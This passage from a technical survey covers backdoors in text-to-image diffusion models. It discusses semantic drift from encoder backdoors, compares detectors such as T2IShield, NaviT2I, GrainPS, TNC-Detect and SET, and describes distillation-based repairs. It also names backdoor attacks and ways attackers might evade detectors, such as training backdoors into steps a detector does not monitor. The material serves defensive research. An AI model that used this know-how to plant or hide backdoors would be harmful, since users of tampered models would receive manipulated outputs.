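| 0.005 | 73.86 | 0.71 | 0.280 |
| 0.01 | 81.07 | 0.77 | 0.296 |
| 0.1 | 101.94 | 0.89 | 0.308 |

A triggered prompt's embedding doesn't have to match the target prompt's embedding exactly for the backdoor to work. When the similarity between them is 0.77, the images match the target almost as well as images made from the target prompt. A repair that moved the triggered embeddings only a short distance from the target would therefore probably leave the backdoor working.

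The z-score doesn't suit target-attribute attacks, and Struppek and colleagues didn't use it for them. These attacks move each prompt to its own target, which is the same request with a new style. If the trigger adds "black and white photo", a triggered prompt for a boat should still differ from a triggered prompt for a dog.

Struppek and colleagues also plotted the embeddings with t-SNE, a method that shows high-dimensional points in two dimensions and tries to keep close neighbours together. They activated ten of an encoder's 32 backdoors. The triggered prompts formed separate clusters, each containing the clean embedding of its target, while the clean prompts had similar positions in the clean and backdoored encoders. Struppek and colleagues warn that such a plot can exaggerate the separation between triggered and clean prompts.

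Chew, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, made similar plots from before and after an attack. A Textual Inversion backdoor moved the trigger "beautiful car" from near phrases such as "beautiful automobile" to beside "chow chow", the target dog breed. The other phrases kept their meaning, so rewording a prompt can avoid the trigger.

### Prompts without the trigger also move

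*When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* (Chen and Zhu, 2026) examines prompts that contain no trigger but are related to the target. In one of its backdoors, the trigger was the character "6" and the target was a black-and-white style. Given the clean prompt "a black and white photo of a cat", the tampered model produced a colour picture. The attack had linked "6" to black-and-white pictures, but it had also damaged the encoder's handling of ordinary requests for them.

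With $E$ for the clean encoder and $\tilde E$ for the tampered one, the drift vector of a prompt $p$ is the difference between its two embeddings:

$$\Delta(p)=\tilde E(p)-E(p)$$

The semantic drift score turns this into a single number that depends only on direction:

$$\mathrm{SDS}(p)=1-\cos\bigl(E(p),\tilde E(p)\bigr)$$

The drift score is 0 when the two embeddings point in the same direction, and it rises as they point further apart. It equals 1 minus the clean similarity that Struppek and colleagues reported, so their average similarity of 0.98 on ordinary captions corresponds to an average drift score of 0.02. When they set $\beta$ to 0, which removes the backdoor loss, the similarity was still only 0.99, so some of this drift comes from retraining the encoder rather than from the backdoor.

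Chen and Zhu measured drift on prompts close to the target. They used the published procedure of Struppek and colleagues to plant target-attribute backdoors in the text encoder of Stable Diffusion v1.4, and left the rest of the model frozen. For each style target, they combined 20 subjects, such as "a woman" or "a bridge", with six descriptions of the style, such as "grayscale photo" and "monochrome photo", to make 120 target-related prompts. The 120 matched controls used neutral descriptions such as "photo". For the dog target, the related prompts named puppies and various breeds. The clean and tampered models started from the same random noise, so differences between their pictures should come from the encoder.

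The average drift score of the target-related prompts was 9.43 times that of the controls for the black-and-white backdoor, 3.17 times for blur and 1.50 times for dog. Because the controls drifted very little, even a large ratio can mean a modest shift. Some target-related prompts also drifted much further than the rest, which the averages don't show.

To check whether the drift affected the pictures, Chen and Zhu used a clean CLIP model to score how well each image matched its prompt. They subtracted the scores of the clean model's images from those of the tampered model's images. The differences stayed near zero for the controls, but scores for black-and-white prompts fell by up to 0.10, about a third of a typical score. Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that both groups vary equally, found a significant difference between the groups ($t=-3.61$, $p<0.001$). If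 each group supplied 120 scores, this $t$ corresponds to a gap of about half a standard deviation. Many black-and-white prompts must therefore still have scored about as well as the controls.

For the dog target, the difference was not significant ($t=0.21$, $p=0.83$). At the 5th percentile, the loss was 0.026 for dog prompts and 0.023 for controls. At the 1st percentile, the controls lost slightly more than the dog prompts. These figures hardly support Chen and Zhu's argument that the worst-affected dog prompts still failed severely.

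Chen and Zhu also fine-tuned an encoder without a backdoor, but they tested it only on general prompts. Without its scores on black-and-white prompts, it is hard to tell how much of the damage comes from the backdoor and how much any fine-tuning would do to a less common style.

### Why the area around the target moves

Chen and Zhu attribute the drift to a conflict between the backdoor loss, which moves triggered prompts, and the utility loss, which holds clean prompts in place. They argue that the target itself therefore barely moves, but the area around it has to change shape to make room for the triggered prompts. For a prompt that is a small step $\delta$ away from the target $x_0$, they approximate the drift as

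$$\Delta(x_0+\delta)\approx\Delta(x_0)+J\delta$$

The matrix $J$, called a Jacobian, describes how the drift changes with a small step in each direction. This first-order approximation treats the change as linear, just as a tangent line approximates a short piece of a curve. If the target hardly moves, $\Delta(x_0)$ is small and most of a neighbour's drift comes from $J\delta$.

In an invented two-dimensional example, the target drifts by 0.01 in the first direction, and $J$ multiplies the first coordinate of a step away from the target by 0.5 and the second by 0. A prompt that is 0.2 away from the target in the first direction drifts by 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.11, eleven times as much as the target. A prompt that is 0.2 away in the second direction drifts by only 0.01. The space has therefore stretched only in the first direction. A matrix that acts in only a few directions, as $J$ does here, has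 low rank.

Chen and Zhu tested this explanation by making small changes of wording, for example from "grayscale photo" to "monochrome photo", and dividing the resulting change in drift by the distance between the two prompts in the clean encoder. Two results fit the explanation: relative to that distance, the drift changed more around black-and-white prompts than around controls, and the differences in drift were more concentrated in two main directions.

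The dog backdoor fits less well, because its changes were spread over more directions. Chen and Zhu suggest this is why styles degrade more than objects. A style such as black and white applies to pictures of almost anything, and the encoder may represent it as a similar shift in many prompts. A change along that direction would then affect all those prompts.

There is less evidence that the target barely moves. The most direct support comes from a separate experiment on an image encoder, where pictures of birds drifted slightly more than pictures of lorikeets, the target. In the text encoder, the prompt that produced the colour picture of a cat contained the target phrase almost word for word, which is hard to reconcile with a target that stays in place. However, each subject has its own target in an attribute attack, so there is no single point to check.

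### Why average scores miss the damage

Struppek and colleagues used captions of everyday photographs as clean test prompts, and few such captions are likely to request a black-and-white picture. An average over them can hide serious damage to a small group of prompts.

Suppose a test has 10,000 prompts, of which 100 (1%) are related to the target. Every prompt scores 0.30 with the clean model, and after the attack those 100 score 0.15. The new average is

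$$\frac{9{,}900\times0.30+100\times0.15}{10{,}000}=0.2985$$

The affected prompts have lost half their score, but the average has fallen by only 0.5%. If all prompts start with the same score, the relative fall in the average equals the share of affected prompts times their relative loss.

FID is even less suited to finding this kind of damage because it doesn't compare images with their prompts. A realistic colour photograph of a cat can improve the score even if the user asked for black and white. Struppek and colleagues found a small rise in FID, to 17.54, but it may not come from the backdoor, since the encoder they trained with $\beta = 0$ scored 17.68.

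Chen and Zhu cite a fall in CLIP score from about 0.30 to 0.28 as an example of a reassuring average, and attribute it to Struppek and colleagues. They appear to have misread that paper. Its CLIP score compares triggered images with the target prompt, so it measures the strength of the attack, not the damage to clean prompts. The argument about averages doesn't depend on this example.

A tester needs prompts close to the target to find local damage, but someone who downloads a tampered model doesn't know the target. If they have a copy of the original encoder, they could compute drift scores for a long list of words and look for the highest, though in Stable Diffusion 1.x they could simply restore the original encoder instead.

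### Other attacks and existing repairs

Chen and Zhu saw a similar pattern with a poisoning attack from *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023). Chen and Zhu's version made the model associate dogs with cats. Dog prompts drifted most, cat prompts drifted less and unrelated prompts hardly drifted. Shan and colleagues had already found that poisoning a word affects concepts close to it. Poisoning "dog" also damages "puppy" and "husky", and poisoning "fantasy art" affects prompts naming a famous fantasy painter. Chen and Zhu found that concepts close to the target can also be damaged.

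Textual Inversion caused almost no damage. The changes in CLIP score centred on zero for both black-and-white prompts and controls, with a few low outliers. The attack only adds a token, and prompts without that token should get the same embeddings as before, so the outliers are probably noise. Semantic drift therefore seems to come from changing weights that many prompts share, which not every encoder-side backdoor does. Chen and Zhu did not test TWIST, which changes only one layer.

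The evidence on image generation covers three attacks, tested mainly on Stable Diffusion v1.4. Newer models with two or three text encoders might respond differently. The drift score can't detect damage from a backdoor in the denoiser, because the text encoder is unchanged, so every prompt scores zero.

Nobody has yet shown whether existing repairs undo the drift, but Chen and Zhu argue that repairs aimed at the trigger do not. Their example is the method in *T2IShield* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which edits the model so that the trigger has the same effect as an empty prompt. This edit should barely change how the model handles other prompts, including those damaged by the drift. Chen and Zhu recommend training the encoder to match a clean one on a wide range of prompts, which is impossible if the only available teacher is the tampered model.

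Their reasoning is plausible, but they report no measurements of a repaired model. The tests in *T2IShield* don't settle the question either, because they use only triggered prompts. The better of its two editing methods reduced the average attack success rate from 0.97 to 0.01 and raised the similarity to clean images from 0.52 to 0.85. A repaired model could achieve both results and still fail on prompts without the trigger, for example by producing a colour picture when someone asks for a black-and-white photo of a cat.

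## What does a backdoor change in the denoiser?

When a trigger activates a backdoor, the denoiser behaves differently than it does during ordinary image generation. This happens even if the attacker altered only the text encoder, because the denoiser then receives altered embeddings. Researchers have found several measurable signs of this difference and built detectors based on them. The detectors check one prompt at a time for a trigger, without knowing the trigger or the target in advance. None of the signs appears clearly with every kind of backdoor.

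### Attention maps become alike

In the earlier example of a boat on a lake, "boats" and "lake" had different cross-attention maps because the words refer to different parts of the picture. *T2IShield* reports that a trigger can make the maps for all the words in a prompt nearly the same shape, which it calls assimilation. This probably happens because the trigger has to suppress the other words to produce a fixed target.

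*T2IShield* has two tests for assimilation. The simpler one measures how far the maps differ from their average. With $M^{(i)}$ for the map of token $i$, averaged over 50 denoising steps, and $\bar M$ for the mean of all $L$ maps, it computes

$$F=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\lVert M^{(i)}-\bar M\rVert_F$$

The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The three maps in the boat example give an $F$ of about 0.35, and three identical maps would give 0. Real maps have many more positions, so their $F$ values are larger. The test flags a prompt when $F$ falls below 2.5.

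The other test also measures how the maps vary together. It compresses each map to 20 numbers and computes the covariance matrix of the compressed maps. It then takes the matrix's logarithm, which makes ordinary linear methods suitable, and applies a linear classifier. The classifier must be trained on labelled examples, and *T2IShield* used 3,000 clean and 3,000 triggered prompts.

The simpler test had an average F1 score of 86.5%, and the covariance test 88.9%. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged prompts that contain a trigger, with recall, the share of triggered prompts that the detector flags. The experiments used two attacks, VillanDiffusion and Struppek and colleagues' encoder attack, Rickrolling. VillanDiffusion was harder to detect, especially with the simpler test, because its maps have similar shapes but different intensities.

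Both attacks replace the whole scene. *Fine-grained Prompt Screening* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) examined the maps for two object backdoors, EvilEdit and a personalisation attack, and found no assimilation. The maps resembled those of a clean prompt, except that the words "beautiful cat" corresponded to a zebra or a backpack. In the paper's tests, *T2IShield*'s F1 score was 36.0% on EvilEdit and 20.4% on the personalisation attack.

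UFID, a detector by Guan and colleagues, looks for the same dominance in finished pictures, so it needs no access to the model's weights. It generates several images from altered versions of a prompt, for example with random phrases added. According to *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, it then links the images in a graph, with each link weighted by similarity. Images that stay alike despite the changes suggest a trigger. UFID works well when the target is one fixed picture, but after an object swap the added phrases still change the background. Xu and colleagues found that it caught every VillanDiffusion prompt but only 3% of EvilEdit prompts.

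### Trigger tokens change activations early

NaviT2I looks for a single token with an unusually large effect. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation*, replace each content word in turn with a padding token. They then measure how much the activations, the numbers that the U-Net's layers output, change in the first denoising step. For a prompt $c$ and its version $c_k$ without word $k$, they compute

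$$V_k=\frac{\delta(c,c_k)}{\lVert E(c)-E(c_k)\rVert_2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the average absolute change in activations within each layer, summed over the layers, and $E$ is the text encoder. Removing an important word should change both the embeddings and the activations. A trigger stands out if removing it changes the activations more than expected from the change in embeddings.

The prompt's score is its largest $V_k$ divided by the average of the values below the top quarter. If six words have values of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 4.0, the lowest four average 1.0 and the score is 4.0. NaviT2I flags a prompt if its score is more than 1.2 standard deviations above the mean for clean prompts. If clean scores follow a normal distribution, this threshold wrongly flags about 12% of clean prompts.

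Zhai and colleagues give a theoretical reason for using the first step. For any two prompts $c$ and $c'$, they show that the difference between a well-trained model's noise predictions has an upper bound of the order

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma_t^2}\right)$$

The variance $\sigma_t^2$ describes how noisy the image is at step $t$, and the constant $\alpha$ is positive as long as the prompt never fully determines the image. The exponential is about 0.61 when $\sigma_t$ is 1 but less than 0.00001 when it is 0.2, so the prompt can make little difference once most of the noise is gone. When Zhai and colleagues switched between a clean and a triggered prompt partway through generation, the final image matched the earlier prompt, even when that prompt was used for fewer steps. However, this is only an upper bound, so it doesn't guarantee that a backdoor will have a large effect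 in the first step.

NaviT2I averaged 89.3% accuracy over eight attack settings, with triggers in half of the test prompts for each. It did worst on EvilEdit, at 71.7%, and on a patch backdoor triggered by the sentence "I like this photo.", at 79.2%. A typical caption has about six content words, so NaviT2I takes about seven denoising steps to check it, compared with 50 for *T2IShield* and 200 for UFID.

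A trigger with no distinctive token should be hard for this method to find. Zhai and colleagues tried to train a denoiser to respond to Bible-style writing, but the backdoor worked on only 28.5% of triggered prompts and also appeared on 16.3% of clean ones, so they judged the attack unsuccessful. But *Trigger without Trace* describes an attack, IBA, that plants a sentence-structure trigger in the text encoder instead. In later tests, NaviT2I could barely distinguish IBA's triggered prompts from clean ones.

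### Object words no longer match their meaning

In a clean model, "beautiful cat" and "cat" have similar keys and values in the cross-attention layers. EvilEdit breaks this similarity when it makes "beautiful cat" produce a zebra. Xu and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch with Rickrolling, VillanDiffusion and personalisation, and used it to build a detector called GrainPS.

GrainPS pairs every word $w$ in a prompt with every object word $o$ and gives each pair an alignment score:

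$$\mathrm{SA}(w,o)=\mathrm{sim}_{\text{attention}}(wo,o)-\mathrm{sim}_{\text{text}}(wo,o)$$

The attention similarity is the average cosine similarity between the keys and values for the pair and those for the object word alone. The text similarity is the same comparison in BERT, a separate language model. Subtracting the text similarity accounts for words that naturally change an object's meaning. "Motorcycle store" differs a lot from "store" in any model, so a low attention similarity for that pair doesn't indicate a backdoor.

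Suppose "beautiful cat" has an attention similarity of 0.4 to "cat" and a text similarity of 0.9. Its score is the difference, -0.5. This is below the threshold of -0.29 that Xu and colleagues derived from 1,000 clean prompts, so "beautiful" counts as disturbing "cat". GrainPS counts how many object words each word disturbs, giving neighbouring words double weight, and flags the prompt if any word's count is too high. It also uses this count to identify the likely trigger.

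GrainPS had an average F1 score of 91.3% over four attacks, including 86.9% on EvilEdit. None of the attacks added a patch. GrainPS would probably miss a patch backdoor in other parts of the U-Net, because its detection score depends only on the text encoder and the key and value matrices, and a patch in the corner need not change the meaning of any object word. It might also miss an attack like TWIST that uses "dog" alone as the trigger. Both "dog" and "brown dog" would then mean "cat", so the comparison between them would look normal.

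### Noise predictions jump between steps

The denoiser's noise prediction normally changes little from one step to the next. In *Backdoor Sentinel*, Wang and colleagues found that triggered prompts cause sudden jumps at some steps. They measure them with the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between two successive predictions:

$$\mathrm{TNC}_t(c)=\mathrm{MSE}\bigl(\hat\epsilon_t(c),\hat\epsilon_{t-1}(c)\bigr)$$

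TNC stands for temporal noise consistency, although a higher value means less consistency. Wang and colleagues' detector, TNC-Detect, compares each value with the values for 500 clean prompts at the same step. An auditor can run it on a log of noise predictions without seeing the model's weights. They also use the steps it identifies to guide a repair.

The threshold has to vary because noise predictions fluctuate more in some steps than in others. Checking many steps at three standard deviations above the clean mean causes too many false alarms in the later, quieter steps, while raising the limit to six everywhere misses anomalies in the early ones. Wang and colleagues therefore set the threshold at

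$$\tau_t=\mu_t+k_t\sigma_t,\qquad k_t=2.5+3.5\,\frac{\sigma_{\max}-\sigma_t}{\sigma_{\max}-\sigma_{\min}}$$

Here $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation for clean prompts at step $t$, and $\sigma_{\max}$ and $\sigma_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest standard deviations among the monitored steps. The multiplier $k_t$ is 2.5 at the step with the most variation and 6 at the step with the least. If the standard deviations range from 0.1 to 0.4, a step with a standard deviation of 0.25 has a multiplier of 4.25. The detector flags a prompt if the value at any monitored step exceeds its threshold. With 50 sampling steps, it monitors the first 30.

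TNC-Detect was 93.8% accurate on a patch backdoor triggered by a zero-width space, but only 74.4% accurate on EvilEdit and 74.9% on DreamBooth. It also depends on the guidance scale, which changes the size of the noise predictions. If a user changes the scale, the clean prompts used for comparison must be run at the same scale, or accuracy drops sharply.

An attacker who knows about the detector could train the backdoor to keep successive predictions similar. Wang and colleagues tried this by adding the squared differences to the attack's loss. Detection became less accurate, but the pictures also became noticeably worse, even for clean prompts.

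### Responses to scaled attention

The detectors described so far mostly observe the model or change the prompt. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, instead change the attention calculation while the model is running. They multiply the attention scores $S$ by a factor $\lambda$ before the softmax and measure how much the layer's output changes:

$$R^\lambda=\mathrm{softmax}(\lambda S)V,\qquad D(\lambda)=\mathrm{MSE}(R^\lambda,R^1)$$

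At the hull in the boat example, the weights for "boats", "on" and "lake" were 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. A factor of 0.2 brings them closer together, to 0.40, 0.27 and 0.33. With a factor of 7, "boats" gets almost all the weight. Li and colleagues found that clean and triggered prompts respond differently to these changes.

Their theorem approximates each group's average response as $\Gamma(\lambda-1)^2$ for factors $\lambda$ close to 1, where $\Gamma$ measures the group's sensitivity. If the two groups have different values of $\Gamma$, their average responses differ. The theorem assumes this difference in $\Gamma$ and doesn't prove that a backdoor must cause it. It also applies only to factors near 1, whereas the detector uses 0.2, 0.3, 7, 10 and 20.

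The theorem also leaves open which group responds more. With two tokens, the output changes at a rate of

$$p_1p_2(s_1-s_2)(v_1-v_2)$$

where $p$, $s$ and $v$ are the tokens' weights, scores and values. If a trigger already takes nearly all the weight, $p_1p_2$ is close to zero and scaling has little effect. A trigger that shares the weight with another word can cause a larger response. The detector, called SET, therefore learns the usual range of responses from clean prompts and flags anything too far from its centre.

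SET had an average AUROC of 95.1% across five attacks. AUROC is the chance that a random triggered prompt gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one, so 50% is no better than guessing. On IBA, the attack whose trigger is a sentence structure, SET reached 92.9%, compared with 54.9% for NaviT2I. But SET's accuracy on IBA was 64.9%, so its cut-off was in the wrong place even though its scores ranked the prompts fairly well.

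SET is also very sensitive to its settings. Its AUROC was 95.1% when trained on 1,000 clean prompts, but 61.8% with 800 and 44.5% with 1,200. Using the first three denoising steps instead of five reduced it from 95.1% to 42.0%. Li and colleagues suggest that extra clean prompts can make the normal range too wide, but that hardly explains why 1,500 prompts did better than 1,200. They may have chosen settings that happened to suit the attacks in the test, so the 95.1% needs independent confirmation.

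### Faint traces and late traces

With a patch backdoor, the attention maps of the user's words stay distinct, and changing those words still changes the picture. Averaging a measure over the whole image also dilutes the patch's effect. If a patch backdoor and a whole-scene backdoor change the noise prediction by the same amount at each position they affect, a patch covering one sixteenth of the image adds one sixteenth as much to the average squared difference.

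NaviT2I and TNC-Detect both do better on patches than on EvilEdit's object swaps, so the size of the target is not the only factor. NaviT2I examines each token separately, so the ordinary words don't hide the trigger's effect. A zebra in place of a dog may also be harder to notice than a fixed patch, because the denoiser can draw it much like any other zebra, whereas the patch is unrelated to the scene around it.

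The DreamBooth backdoor's traces appear later than those of the patch backdoors. Wang and colleagues found only slight disturbances in the early steps and clearer ones in the middle or later steps. NaviT2I misses these later disturbances because it checks only the first step. The backdoor turns a dog into a particular toy dog with a roughly similar outline. The early steps settle the layout, so they may look normal, with the difference appearing only when the model starts to add detail. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

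An attacker might try to hide a backdoor in the steps that TNC-Detect doesn't monitor. When Wang and colleagues trained patch backdoors only on the last 40% of the denoising process, the attacks never succeeded. When they trained on the first 60%, the attacks succeeded 100% of the time, and TNC-Detect detected them with about 94% accuracy. They argue that the late steps only refine details and can't change what the picture shows. This argument is convincing for patches, but they did not test a backdoor whose target is a fine detail, such as a texture.

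### How the detectors compare

Wang and colleagues tested five detectors on the same attacks, using Stable Diffusion v1.4 and equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts. The table gives each detector's accuracy in per cent.

| Detector | Patch, zero-width space | Patch, sentence | EvilEdit | VillanDiffusion | DreamBooth | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield, simpler test | 51.6 | 49.6 | 51.0 | 63.7 | 53.1 | 53.8 |
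| T2IShield, covariance test | 50.9 | 51.1 | 49.1 | 72.4 | 59.1 | 56.5 |
| UFID | 50.9 | 58.9 | 54.2 | 91.9 | 66.7 | 64.5 |
| NaviT2I | 91.4 | 74.5 | 63.4 | 93.9 | 52.7 | 75.1 |
| TNC-Detect | 93.8 | 91.2 | 74.4 | 96.2 | 74.9 | 86.1 |

Guessing would score 50%, so both *T2IShield* tests are nearly useless outside VillanDiffusion. *T2IShield* reports much higher F1 scores. The difference in metric explains little of the gap, because with equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts, its precision and recall correspond to accuracies of about 84% and 89%. Most of the gap comes from the choice of attacks. *T2IShield* covers only whole-scene backdoors, and VillanDiffusion is the only one of those in the table. *T2IShield* also trained its covariance classifier on the same two attacks it used for testing, though with different triggers.

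NaviT2I's fall from 89.3% to 75.1% comes largely from one attack, personalisation. NaviT2I's own paper includes versions of all five attacks in the table, and its accuracy on them averages 87.4%. Personalisation accounts for about 70% of the difference between that average and 75.1%, since NaviT2I scored 95.6% on it in its own paper and 52.7% here. Zhai and colleagues' backdoor made the phrase "* car" produce a chow chow, a much larger visual change than in Wang and colleagues' backdoor, which replaced a dog with a toy dog.

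The choice of prompts also affects how accurate a detector appears. For EvilEdit and personalisation, Zhai and colleagues kept only triggered prompts that produced the target. Wang and colleagues describe no such filter, and their EvilEdit backdoor worked on only 46.8% of triggered prompts. When the trigger fails, a detector that labels the prompt clean may be right about the picture but is still counted as wrong. Their EvilEdit test could also make detection easier, because all the triggered prompts mentioned dogs and none of the clean ones did, so a detector might partly be telling dog prompts from other prompts.

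Across three papers, average accuracy depends a lot on who runs the test. Each column covers a different set of attacks.

| Detector | Tests in the NaviT2I paper | Tests in the SET paper | Tests in the TNC-Detect paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield, simpler test | 60.4 | 60.0 | 53.8 |
| T2IShield, covariance test | 67.6 | 76.2 | 56.5 |
| UFID | 59.0 | 60.4 | 64.5 |
| NaviT2I | 89.3 | 77.6 | 75.1 |
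| SET | – | 84.8 | – |
| TNC-Detect | – | – | 86.1 |

In every column, the detector that the paper introduces scores best. NaviT2I scored more than ten points lower when other groups tested it, and SET and TNC-Detect might too. Some results also conflict. Li and colleagues report 97.0% accuracy for the covariance test on BadT2I, but the other two papers found it close to chance. The papers may have used different BadT2I targets or trained the classifier on different examples. None of the three comparisons includes GrainPS, although its own reported results on EvilEdit look better than any other detector's.

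Backdoors are harder to detect in newer models. Stable Diffusion 3 doesn't predict noise directly, so Wang and colleagues compared successive latents instead. They detected the two patch backdoors with accuracies of 76.7% and 85.4%, while NaviT2I did no better than chance. Zhai and colleagues had more success with NaviT2I on version 3.5, but they tested it against a different attack, Rickrolling. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) extends testing to version 3.5 and to two attacks from 2026, and also measures how often a detector identifies every token of the trigger.

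All these accuracy figures come from tests in which about half the prompts contain a trigger, far more than a real service would receive. If one prompt in 1,000 contained a trigger, 100,000 prompts would include 100 triggered ones. A detector that caught all 100 but also flagged 5% of the clean prompts would raise 4,995 false alarms, about 98% of its total.

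## How can a teacher show a backdoored model what to unlearn?

A detector can block triggered prompts, but the backdoor stays in the model. Removing it means changing the weights until a triggered prompt produces the same picture as it would without the trigger. This training needs examples of the correct output, which a teacher model can supply.

### Removing the trigger without damaging the rest

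The repair has the same form as the attacks that copy a teacher, with the clean prompt in place of the target. For a backdoor in the denoiser, it combines two losses:

$$L_{\text{remove}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\epsilon_S(z_t,t,c_\rho)-\epsilon_T(z_t,t,c)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

$$L_{\text{keep}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\epsilon_S(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_T(z_t,t,c)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

The student $\epsilon_S$ starts as a copy of the tampered denoiser, and the teacher $\epsilon_T$ stays frozen. Both receive the same noisy latent $z_t$ and step $t$. The embeddings of the clean and triggered prompts are $c$ and $c_\rho$. The repairer minimises $L_{\text{remove}}+\lambda L_{\text{keep}}$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight given to clean prompts.

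Without $L_{\text{remove}}$, training never includes the trigger and does little to change the student's response to it. If the teacher is a frozen copy of the tampered model, $L_{\text{keep}}$ is zero from the start, so training changes nothing. A clean teacher would do little better, since the patch backdoor of Zhai and colleagues survived long training on ordinary images.

Without $L_{\text{keep}}$, training can correct the output for triggered prompts but damage the output for clean ones. Imagine a model whose output is the sum of two numbers, 1 for the word "dog" and 4 for the trigger. The triggered prompt gives 5, and the teacher's clean output is 1. Because both numbers affect the output equally, gradient descent lowers each by 2, leaving -1 for "dog" and 2 for the trigger. The triggered prompt now gives the correct 1, but the clean prompt gives -1. Adding $L_{\text{keep}}$ prevents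 this, because both losses are zero only when "dog" is 1 and the trigger is 0.

Training on many different prompts reduces the damage. With ten words instead of one, every example lowers the trigger's number, but only one in ten lowers the number for any given word. The trigger's number ends at 0.36, and each word's number falls by 0.36 instead of 2. This may be why self-knowledge distillation with cross-attention guidance (SKD-CAG), the method of Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues, doesn't need a separate clean-prompt loss.

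The teacher's weights must also stay fixed during training. If the same loss updated both models, training could make their outputs match by causing them to draw the patch on clean prompts too.

### Four possible teachers

A repairer might use any of four teachers, depending on what they have and what they know about the backdoor.

| Teacher | What the repairer needs | What could be wrong with it |
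|---|---|---|
| Trusted original model | Untampered weights of the same model | It lacks any later fine-tuning, and the "original" may itself be tampered |
| Fine-tuned copy of the suspect model | Clean images with captions | The backdoor may survive the fine-tuning |
| Suspect model, given the clean prompt | The trigger, or part of it | The attack may also have damaged clean prompts |
| Different model, used only for its images | A triggered prompt and access to the other model | It may have a backdoor or draw badly |

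Someone who has the trusted original can often use it and discard the tampered copy, unless the copy has had valuable later training. Wang and colleagues point out that a service provider who switches to another model loses the abilities that made its service distinctive. Using the original as a teacher only partly solves this, because the original lacks those abilities too. If it provides the targets for $L_{\text{keep}}$, the student will gradually unlearn what the provider added. The provider could use the suspect model for $L_{\text{keep}}$ and the original only for $L_{\text{remove}}$, but a triggered prompt would then produce a picture in the original model's style.

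SKD-CAG avoids the problem by using a frozen copy of the suspect model as the teacher. The teacher receives the clean prompt, and the student receives the triggered one. The teacher includes all the later fine-tuning, and the repairer needs neither a clean model nor the original training data. But the method assumes that deleting the trigger leaves the user's request intact.

It also assumes that the suspect model handles clean prompts correctly. If the attack has caused the semantic drift that Chen and Zhu describe, a student that copies this teacher learns to repeat its clean-prompt mistakes on triggered prompts, and $L_{\text{keep}}$ preserves those mistakes on clean prompts.

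Wang and colleagues use a different model as the reference and generate images from the suspicious prompt with the trigger still in place. A model without the backdoor should produce roughly what the rest of the prompt describes. They then add noise to each image and train the tampered model to predict that noise from the same prompt, so they don't need to identify which word is the trigger. The two models can have different architectures, and they used images from Stable Diffusion v1.4 to repair the larger SDXL. They don't require proof that the reference model is clean in general, only a check that it behaves normally on the detected prompt, for example by looking at a few of its images. This seems a reasonable standard for removing one backdoor, though training on a weaker model's images may also teach the repaired model to generate images like the weaker model's.

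### Neural attention distillation

Using a fine-tuned copy as the teacher comes from earlier work on image classifiers, where the trigger is a visual pattern that makes the backdoored classifier give a label chosen by the attacker. *Neural Attention Distillation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the defender has a small set of clean training images and doesn't know the trigger. The defender fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored classifier on these images and uses it as the teacher. The student is the original backdoored classifier.

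The method, NAD, compares where the two networks are active. With $F_i$ for the activations in channel $i$ of a layer with $C$ channels, the attention map and the loss are

$$A(F)=\sum_{i=1}^{C}|F_i|^2,\qquad L_{\text{NAD}}=\left\lVert\frac{A(F_T)}{\lVert A(F_T)\rVert_2}-\frac{A(F_S)}{\lVert A(F_S)\rVert_2}\right\rVert_2$$

The subscripts $T$ and $S$ mark the teacher and the student. Dividing each map by its length removes differences in overall strength, so the loss compares only their patterns across the image. Despite the name, these maps involve no text and are not cross-attention maps. Training the student minimises this loss at three depths in the network, together with the usual classification loss on the clean images.

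With 5% of the clean training data, NAD reduced the average success rate of six attacks from 99.0% to 7.2%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 83.5% to 80.8%. Fine-tuning alone left the success rate at 37.4%. Li and colleagues also make the teacher by fine-tuning, so the student can end up cleaner than its teacher. They suggest that the attention maps, which add up all the channels, let training correct backdoored neurons that clean images don't activate. But after 20 passes through the data, the student overfitted to its partly cleaned teacher. They recommend stopping once accuracy on held-out images no longer improves, at around the fifth pass.

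A teacher has to be good at the task as well as free of the backdoor. When the untreated backdoored model taught a fine-tuned student, the attack's success rate fell only slightly. A teacher trained from scratch on the clean 5% had no backdoor, but it was only 61% accurate. Against one attack, it removed the backdoor about as well as the fine-tuned teacher did, but the student's accuracy was 74.5% instead of 81.2%.

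In *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022) argue that attacks still succeed too often to ignore after NAD. Their method matches the relations between attention maps as well as the maps themselves. In the best case they report, the attack success rate is 94.85% lower than with NAD. *SDBC* (2023) applies self-distillation to the same problem, again for defenders with very little clean data.

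NAD gives the teacher and student the same clean images, so the student learns only from the difference between their weights. SKD-CAG instead starts them with identical weights and gives them different prompts. Because NAD relies on a difference in weights, it works only if fine-tuning has already weakened the teacher's backdoor, which makes it a doubtful choice for text-to-image models. Fine-tuning might leave a patch backdoor like that of Zhai and colleagues intact, and the student would then not unlearn it.

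### Erasing a concept with a frozen copy

In 2023, researchers began using frozen copies of image generators to remove concepts. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, wanted to remove nudity, artists' styles and whole classes of object, given only the concept's name. They start from a probability. If $\theta^*$ are the original weights and $c$ is the concept, the edited model should produce an image $x$ with probability

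$$P_\theta(x)\propto\frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

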